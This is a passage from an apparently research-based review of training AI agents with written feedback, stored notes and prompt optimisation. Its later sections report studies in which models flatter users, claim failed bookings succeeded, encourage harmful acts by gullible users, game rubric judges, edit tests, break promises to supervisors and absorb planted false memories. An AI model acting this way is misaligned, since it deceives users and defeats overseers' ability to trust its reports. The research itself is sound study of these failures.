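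Critiques and solutions also had opposite effects on words of hesitation. On the puzzles, a teacher with a critique preferred a word such as "Wait" or "Actually" at 23.9% of the tokens after an error, compared with 7.7% elsewhere. A teacher with a solution did so at 4.9% of the tokens in both places.

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared training methods on a 1.7-billion-parameter student model. The student averaged 19.7% on mathematics problems when trained with GRPO, 30.6% when its teacher was given a solution, and 35.8% when its teacher was given a step-by-step critique. The test had only 30 problems with 12 attempts at each, so the critique's lead over the solution was 19 answers out of 360. The scores are also each method's best result during training rather than its last.

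To write each critique, the critic, a model with 32 billion parameters, copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. When it instead wrote only "this step is correct", the teacher lowered the probability of the correct step, because the step's wording no longer appeared in the prompt.

A critic that rewrites can also pass on its own biases. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) describes an experiment with image generators in which the critic corrected real errors but added warm sunset light to every revised description. The student could not distinguish the added light from the corrections, and the share of its images with a sunset rose from 2.2% to over 80%.

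### Proposed remedies

Yang and colleagues' remedy, RLSD, lets the reward decide whether a token becomes more or less likely, and lets the teacher decide only by how much. With $P_T$ and $P_S$ for the teacher's and student's probabilities of the token $y_t$, and $A$ for GRPO's advantage, each token's advantage is:

$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\big], \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{P_T(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}$$

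"Clip" keeps $w_t$ between 0.8 and 1.2. In a failed answer, tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability receive a larger penalty, but no token can receive a reward.

On five tests of reasoning about images, RLSD averaged 56.2%, GRPO 53.9%, SDPO 52.7% and OPSD 52.5%. The SDPO teacher saw a successful attempt but no error messages, so this wasn't a test of SDPO with written feedback. RLSD's lead over GRPO is also oddly large. Since $\lambda$ started at 0.5 and fell to 0 over the first 50 of 200 steps, the teacher could never change an advantage by more than 10%, and the last 150 steps were plain GRPO.

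RLSD's safety limits what it can learn. Like GRPO, it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The teacher also can't raise the probability of a better option that the student didn't choose, so the content of a correction is lost. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) keeps both the safety and the content of corrections by using GRPO for correct answers and SDPO for failed ones.

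Other remedies try to improve the teacher's signal. Purified OPSD uses an extra teacher that is given the solution but not the problem. It discounts whatever that teacher can predict, since this must come from the solution's wording rather than from reasoning about the problem. In Qiu and Agarwal's tests with thinking mode on throughout, students trained this way scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting scores after 100 steps, while those trained with ordinary OPSD scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below. Robert and Qader describe a method that relies mainly on a teacher shown only the first half of a solution. This method reduced the use of shortcuts by more than 20%.

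Changing the teacher slowly may also help. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), which used written feedback on chemistry questions, a frozen teacher worked best, and the fastest-changing one left the student worse than before training. Agents can also learn to predict the environment's responses, as RLTF-FM's agent learns to predict critiques. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports that this made the teacher more useful to agents that use tools. However, learning to predict responses without self-distillation made these agents worse than untrained agents.

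Qiu and Agarwal also want researchers to run the same training with and without the extra information, to see what it adds. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) makes this comparison for SDPO with real error messages. On a task of writing fast programs for graphics chips, a 120-billion-parameter model scored 26.3% when the teacher was given feedback from running the programs and 30.4% when it was given only the prompt. The feedback version scored lower in all three runs, though scores varied widely between runs. The paper suggests that so large a model may have already learned what the error messages would add, and that smaller models or harder tasks might benefit more.

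## Keeping the lesson as text instead of changing the weights

An agent can learn from a critique without changing its model's weights. It can keep the lesson as text in its prompt, in notes it reads before each task, or in the work itself if that is a document or a program. HELiX works this way, and so does Gao and colleagues' agent, which looks up descriptions of users' preferences. This approach also suits models whose weights only their developer can change.

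### Reflexion: attempt, reflect, retry

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of this approach. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator marks the attempt as a success or a failure. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short note on what went wrong. The agent then tries the task again with the note in its prompt. It keeps only the last one to three notes.

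In one example, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then looked for a lamp on desk 2 and failed. It wrote a note that the lamp was on desk 1 and succeeded on the second attempt.

Over 12 rounds of attempts, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. An agent that retried without notes stopped improving after about six rounds. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, Reflexion solved 91%, while GPT-4 solved 80% at the time.

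The notes helped only when the agent could tell whether it had failed. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% by itself and 68% when it wrote its own tests and then notes on the failures. With tests but no notes, it still solved 60%. With notes but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it tried to fix programs that already worked. In the simulated shop WebShop, the notes didn't help, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds.

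### GEPA: rewriting the prompt

A note about the lamp on desk 1 is useless in another room. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, looks for instructions that help with a whole type of task. It starts with one simple prompt and builds up a pool by repeating these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the agent with it on a few training tasks.
2. Collect the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and any comments from the evaluator, such as compiler errors.
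3. Have a language model read all this, work out which instructions caused the failures, and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same tasks and discard it unless the score improves.
5. Score the surviving prompt on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

GEPA sometimes edits a prompt other than the best one overall. Suppose prompt A handles eight of ten database repairs, while prompt B handles only five, including the two that A fails. Editing only A would ignore whatever in B's instructions helps with those two. GEPA therefore considers every prompt that has the top score on at least one task, unless another prompt makes it redundant. It picks one of these at random, with better odds for prompts that lead on more tasks. On four benchmarks, this raised the average score by 12.4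 points, compared with 6.1 points for always editing the best prompt.

One of the systems answers questions by searching twice. Its original prompt for the second search was a single line. GEPA replaced it with instructions to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first result gives a parish's population but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

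The table compares GEPA with GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
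| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA won on five of the six benchmarks with 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer" counts only the rollouts before GEPA found its best prompt. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best results.

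The comparison probably overstates GEPA's advantage, because 24,000 rollouts is a small number for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, which suggests it had barely started to learn the task.

### Feedback Descent: improving the work itself

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes a method that edits the work directly, guided by an evaluator's comments. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) used it in *Feedback Descent* to improve drawings, prompts and molecules.

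Feedback Descent keeps the best version so far. A language model reads it, along with all the earlier feedback, and proposes a new version. An evaluator compares the two and explains its choice. If the new version wins, it replaces the old one. Either way, the explanation is added to the earlier feedback.

The molecules had to bind to a given protein and resemble a usable drug. In the Stanford post's example, one molecule scores 5.0 and another 4.2. The detailed feedback shows that the first is more drug-like but binds weakly because it lacks a chemical group that the second has. An obvious next step is to add that group to the first molecule, but nobody could work that out from the two scores.

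The table gives average scores across six proteins.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| Best of 260,155 compounds in a database, for each protein | 9.89 |
| REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method | 8.90 |
| Feedback Descent, told only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| Independent proposals without feedback | 8.13 |
| Feedback Descent, with explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

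Feedback Descent also needed 3.8 times fewer simulated binding tests than REINVENT. But its language model read a description of each protein and comparisons with known compounds, which REINVENT did not have. The versions with reduced feedback are therefore better evidence that the explanations mattered, because without explanations the same procedure did worse than REINVENT. All the scores come from computer simulations, so they don't show that the molecules would work as drugs.

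Feedback Descent performed about as well as GEPA at optimizing prompts. Averaged over four benchmarks, Feedback Descent scored 62.4 and GEPA 61.3 with Qwen3, while with GPT-4.1 Mini they scored 66.6 and 67.0. *TextualRL* (2026) describes a newer method that also edits only the text given to a fixed model. This method had the highest average score of those compared on each of five models.

### Text and weights on the same tasks

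In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) gave reinforcement learning a much larger budget and compared it with GEPA and with their own method, *fast-slow training*, which alternates between the two. Every six training steps, GEPA updates a set of up to eight prompts. The model then attempts each problem with every prompt, and reinforcement learning updates its weights.

The table gives accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on predicting the output of programs (CodeIO) and checking difficult claims (HoVer-hard).

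| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA only | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Fast-slow training | 43.7% | 22.9% |

With about 280,000 rollouts on CodeIO, reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much as GEPA. Optimising the prompt once before reinforcement learning made no lasting difference, because training eventually built the same lessons into the weights. In mathematics, nearly all of fast-slow training's improvement came from changing the weights, although the model used there was also worse at following instructions.

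Keeping lessons as text helped the model start learning much sooner. On an artificial task of finding a path through a graph, reinforcement learning alone earned almost no reward for about 250 steps, while fast-slow training began to succeed at around step 50. This was because the written feedback showed where each path went wrong, and GEPA used that feedback to write prompts that solved a few problems. Reinforcement learning then had some successes to learn from.

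Fast-slow training matched reinforcement learning's best score with 16% to 51% fewer rollouts, even counting the ones GEPA used. But each training step took about twice as long on CodeIO.

### Cost, storage and transfer

The model has to process a lesson kept in its prompt on every call, whereas a lesson trained into the weights adds no computation. Over a million calls, a 1,000-token prompt adds a billion tokens. GEPA's prompts are up to nine times shorter than those from an earlier method that includes worked examples in them.

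A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical model that can read a million tokens at once and needs half of them for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. A newer model could then inherit the notes and compress them. An agent can also store more notes than it can read at once and look up the relevant ones, but Tayal and colleagues point out that a larger store needs more complex retrieval.

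A prompt developed for one model can be reused on another, while a change to a model's weights generally can't. Prompts that GEPA developed using Qwen3 raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But a prompt made for a different model can also lower performance. When Tiwari and colleagues gave their trained HoVer-hard model a prompt optimised for the original model, its accuracy fell from 21.2% to 17.9%.

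General lessons transfer better to new tasks. GEPA's advice about second searches applies to many questions, while a molecule that binds to one protein may be useless for another.

Training the weights can also make later lessons harder to learn. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Tiwari and colleagues' model scored close to zero throughout 400 steps of training on HoVer-hard. After fast-slow training on mathematics, it learned HoVer-hard almost as well as a fresh model did. This is probably because fast-slow training keeps some of the lessons in prompts and so changes the model less. At equal reward, the model's KL divergence from the original was up to 70% lower with fast-slow training than with reinforcement learning.

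### Should lessons end up in the weights?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that the weights should change. He compares relying on written notes to having a student try the saxophone once, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to another beginner. However good the notes are, the next student still can't play.

Patel also argues that notes don't scale. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each token of context takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, while the weights hold 0.075 bits for each token of training text. Patel thinks this compression helps a model generalise, as people do when they remember the point of an experience rather than every detail.

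Ordinary weight updates need far more data than one user provides. Patel notes that Cursor's model for predicting edits learns from over 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. He mainly suggests on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is the model with a whole work session in its context. If the user gives the week's work a thumbs up, the base model learns to match that teacher. This would inherit the problems of self-distillation, such as students that refer to information they can't see. A thumbs up can also reward work that only looks successful. Tiwari and colleagues tried distilling the benefit of their prompts into the weights, but this worked less well than fast-slow training.

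The saxophone analogy fits skills that a model lacks, and the mathematics result is consistent with that. The analogy fits less well when the model already has the skill and needs to know when to use it. A model that can read dates doesn't need practice to follow the rule that a backup must be older than the fault.

One argument for text is that people can control it. The database's owner can read that rule, add an exception for routine tests, or delete it. Removing the same lesson from the weights would require more training, which could have side effects. Stanford AI Lab also argues that text can take in new feedback immediately, while updating the weights may damage older abilities because the knowledge in them is so entangled.

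But the effects of a readable prompt can still be hard to predict. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for harmful prompts. One prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to ordinary instructions, and GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Usually the model ended its response with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

### When a stored lesson is wrong

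A wrong note can mislead an agent every time the agent reads it. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes planting false details in an agent's memory. At the end of the conversation, 80% of them remained, and the agent quoted them in 97% of its wrong answers. The false details raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or images supported the right answer. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that correcting the memory stopped errors more effectively than correcting the conversation alone.

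Written lessons can make a model perform worse even when the experience behind them is sound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could always solve without notes. They showed the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

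Zhang and colleagues also let coding agents manage their own notes over 400 steps of similar puzzles.

| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The notes helped every model at first, but only Claude Sonnet 5 was still ahead at the end. The models had merged lessons from dissimilar puzzles and left out when each lesson applied. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) also found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, often on tasks that looked similar but needed a different approach.

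Deleting a bad note may not be enough, because the error can return in the way Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. For example, an agent's notes might wrongly say to use the newest backup. The agent follows this rule on the next ten repairs and stores a record of each. If someone then deletes the rule, the agent may read those records and write it again. Wang and colleagues found links between earlier and later lessons that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

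One remedy for faulty lessons is to store only what the agent did and how it turned out. For each new task, the agent can write guidance from the relevant records and discard it afterwards. Across three benchmarks and three models, this averaged 60% success, compared with 54% for reading the stored records directly. Storing written lessons averaged 49%, still better than the 41% for an agent with no memory.

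The records can also mislead the agent if it judges its own success. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites work in which agents gave wrong attempts high marks, stored them, and later reused them. Tayal and colleagues add that notes can go out of date, and that an attacker who gets text into an agent's memory can influence its later sessions.

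## When agents learn to please the source of feedback

Agents sometimes overrate their own work, and training can teach them to make other judges overrate it too. Feedback reflects what a judge noticed and liked, so an agent can earn better feedback by doing better work or by making the same work look better. Reinforcement learning strengthens both behaviors, so an agent can learn to make its work look better without intending to deceive.

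Here is how the database agent could get better feedback without a better repair.

| Channel | What the agent could learn to do |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail check that only tests whether the service runs | Restart the service with the corrupted records still in place |
| Thumbs up or down | Tell the owner that the repair worked |
| Preference comparison | Write a longer and more confident report |
| Rubric | Mention the backup's date without comparing it with the date of the fault |
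| Critique | Repeat phrases that the reviewer has praised before |
| Edits, where fewer changes count as better | Leave doubtful steps out of the report, so the reviewer finds less to change |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

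OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A weighted sum of feedback signals can start to reward flattery quite suddenly. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings have 10% of the weight, the flattering answer's total score is 0.13 lower than the honest one's. If they have 30%, it is 0.01 higher, and training starts to favour flattery.

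The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI doesn't separate their effects, so the clicks probably contributed, but this isn't proven.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. In a small live trial, users seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one was prone to miss much the same problems as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

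Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a release even when live trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of. But long-term satisfaction is still the user's opinion, and some people may stay satisfied for years with an adviser who always agrees with them.

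### Finding the users who can be manipulated

The GPT-4o update flattered users in general. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can also learn to treat some users differently from others. The researchers started with a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. They trained the model with KTO on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

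In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, act as if it hadn't tried yet, or talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence, and the model learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

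Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting reward such encouragement. Each conversation included background on the user, which for this 2% suggested that the person was gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else sound advice. It also learned to encourage them when the background didn't say that they were gullible.

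Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose each user gives +1 or −1, and 2% reward encouragement while 98% reward sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns 0.96 on average, while giving each group what it rewards earns 1. Nothing in the reward discourages treating them differently, and the difference in reward is too small to show up clearly in an average. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% of users rewarding encouragement scored the same as the original.

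Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training set, hardly reduced the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings but talked users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and chose situations where they expected trouble. They concede that the feedback isn't typical of real users, but argue that a small minority who respond this way would be enough to cause the problem. Training on real users has so far produced milder versions of it, such as the needless goodbyes of Meta's chatbot and the unnecessary questions of Cursor's programming model. Kongsilp's simulated customers sincerely thanked the model for work it had not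 done because, like the people booking trips, they couldn't see the result.

### Persuasive answers and human raters

Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that the model can then learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

One way for an agent to win approval is to agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that an answer was more likely to win a comparison if it matched the user's views. Models may also pick up sycophancy from the text used in pre-training, and in 2024 Williams and colleagues still considered it unclear how much came from that text and how much from training on comparisons.

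Agents can also learn to be more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training models to answer questions and write programs made them better at persuading human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

To test whether the imperfect reward was the cause, the researchers repeated the training with a perfect one, which the model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the model wasn't rewarded for good explanations, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". These results support the view that the first models learned to persuade because their reward was imperfect. They also show that human approval can underrate a model, since a developer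 who relied on it might have rejected the more accurate one.

### Gaming judges and rubrics

In much of the work from 2025 and 2026, a language model takes the human rater's place. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a judge's score for an answer $y$ as a sum:

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Reward hacking is then a rise in the average of $B$ during training. Since GRPO cancels any bias that affects all answers equally, the policy can exploit only a bias that favours some answers over others.

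Nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$ directly, so researchers compare the training judge with a stronger one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. The weaker training judge was GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used in their main comparison. The stronger training judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with open weights. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the rubric items the policy had just started to get credit for and measured the share, weighted by importance, for which three leading models all rejected that credit.

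| Training judge | Subject | Wrong credits early in training | Wrong credits at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% | No upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% | No upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o mini as the judge, about two-thirds of the new credit the policy received was wrong. The share of wrong credit also rose for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving. The three reference models can be wrong too, though they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

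Both training judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, a rubric item asked for several things and the judge gave credit to an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted something related but different. If a rubric for the database repair included "restores a clean backup and checks the records", the judge might give full credit to an agent that never checked the records.

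A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. When the model was trained with the stronger judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred its answers, but evaluators without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because most of the rubric items rewarded an answer for including something. A longer answer satisfies more of these items but has more room for errors that no item penalises.

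*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of rubric items at every training step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. The two methods can be combined, but someone still has to notice what the rubric lacks.

Feedback is even easier to exploit when a model judges itself. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, asked a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters to score each of its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the scores as rewards. The 60 runs produced very different results. In one, the model learned to describe its answer as "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model that small is a poor judge, but the example shows how self-scoring can teach a model to praise its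 own answers.

### Learning what the grader wants

The policies in these rubric experiments may only have picked up habits that happened to score well. A more capable model could also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

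The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict:

1. A language model wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles. In these, the grader preferred one style of programming, for example single quotation marks, while users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite.
2. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
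3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared their style.

They put the preferences in training documents because a model that reads them in its prompt may recognise a test. If $p_1$ is the share of programs with single quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and $p_2$ is the share when the grader prefers double ones, the measure is:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

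A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. With shares of 80% and 30%, $\Delta$ is 2.2.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The results changed much less over the run when the conflict was between two of those three parties instead of with the grader.

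Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents. So the documents could make it honest, but mainly when they said the grader rewarded honesty. When they said that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, it nearly always broke the promise.

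Models that had learned to cheat gave similar results. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B that edited the tests it was supposed to pass. On one style preference, this version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Another model, Kimi K2.5, shifted by 2 points before such training and 15 after.

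The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reported no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the test may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

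### Why varied training might encourage it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help developers find and address the pressures that encourage misaligned traits.

Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In each attempt, the agent either reasons about the grader or relies on a task-specific skill, and whichever earns more reward becomes more common. If 1,000 attempts are split evenly among 10 tasks, each task-specific skill gets at most 100 attempts of practice, compared with at most 10 if there are 100 tasks. But reasoning about what the grader will check may help on every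 task, so practicing it on one can improve it for all the others. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it was very rare at the start.

This result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about the grader helps on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. One reader objected that reasoning about the grader takes effort, and that a model that still needs the specific skill to do the task may gain more by improving it. Another reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers between tasks, so generality alone doesn't make a skill reward-seeking. If the hypothesis is right, developers face a trade-off, because varied training is also a standard way to make a model's abilities general.

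### Does richer feedback resist gaming?

The argument for written critiques is that they can specify how the agent misled the user. If an agent falsely claims to have booked a trip, a thumbs down could mean that the user disliked the tone. With the comment "the tool returned an error, but you said the trip was booked", the false claim is clear, and self-distillation could then lower the probability of those particular words. Self-distillation also has no total score for the agent to maximize, so it doesn't directly reward the agent for eliciting praise.

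But the critic has to know about the error. A user who can't see it will write "Thanks!", and a teacher that reads this reply has no reason to object to the lie. An automatic check of the booking record would catch the lie even if it returned only pass or fail, so access to the right information matters more here than detailed feedback.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested rubrics, which are more detailed than a single overall score, and found that splitting the goal into items did not prevent gaming. A stronger judge greatly reduced gaming, but items missing from the rubric remained a problem. DR Tulu's changing rubric comes closest to naming a trick during training, because it added penalties for bad habits as they appeared. Shao and colleagues found that it had a small effect on benchmark scores, but they did not measure its effect on gaming.

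Written criteria have a clearer measured benefit in detecting when training has gone wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric $C$ in its prompt, then measured how much less probable each answer $y$ was without it:

$$\Delta_C = \frac{1}{|y|}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

This measure is normally negative, and its average moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. In all four main runs, the average correlated closely with the scores from the three reference models (0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the average stopped improving in the middle of training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore use the average to decide when to stop training, without paying for stronger judges.

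Richer feedback may also make some problems worse. Text gives the agent more to imitate, including the critic's mistakes. This effect was measured in the image generator that learned to add sunsets from its critic's rewrites. Text can also carry instructions. A malicious user can do only limited damage with one thumbs up, but can write a comment asking for unsafe behaviour, and a teacher that reads it may comply. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn of this risk in training on users' replies, but did not measure it.

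An agent risks misleading its critic whenever the critic reads the agent's own account of its work. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved convincing wrong answers, and a critic convinced by such an answer will write a favourable critique. Asking the critic to write more doesn't help if they haven't noticed the error.

Naming a trick in feedback may also teach the agent what the critic notices. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, the model switched to a subtler tactic when a filter removed obvious lies. Højmark and colleagues suggest that training a reward-seeking model to behave well may change only its beliefs about what graders reward, not its underlying preferences. A detailed critique would give such a model more information about the critic than a score would.

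Neither Williams and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues compared critiques with scores, so their results don't settle whether critiques help. A direct test would train two copies of an agent with the same critic, giving one copy the full critiques and the other only the verdicts. A separate judge with access to the tool records would then count how often each copy falsely claimed success.
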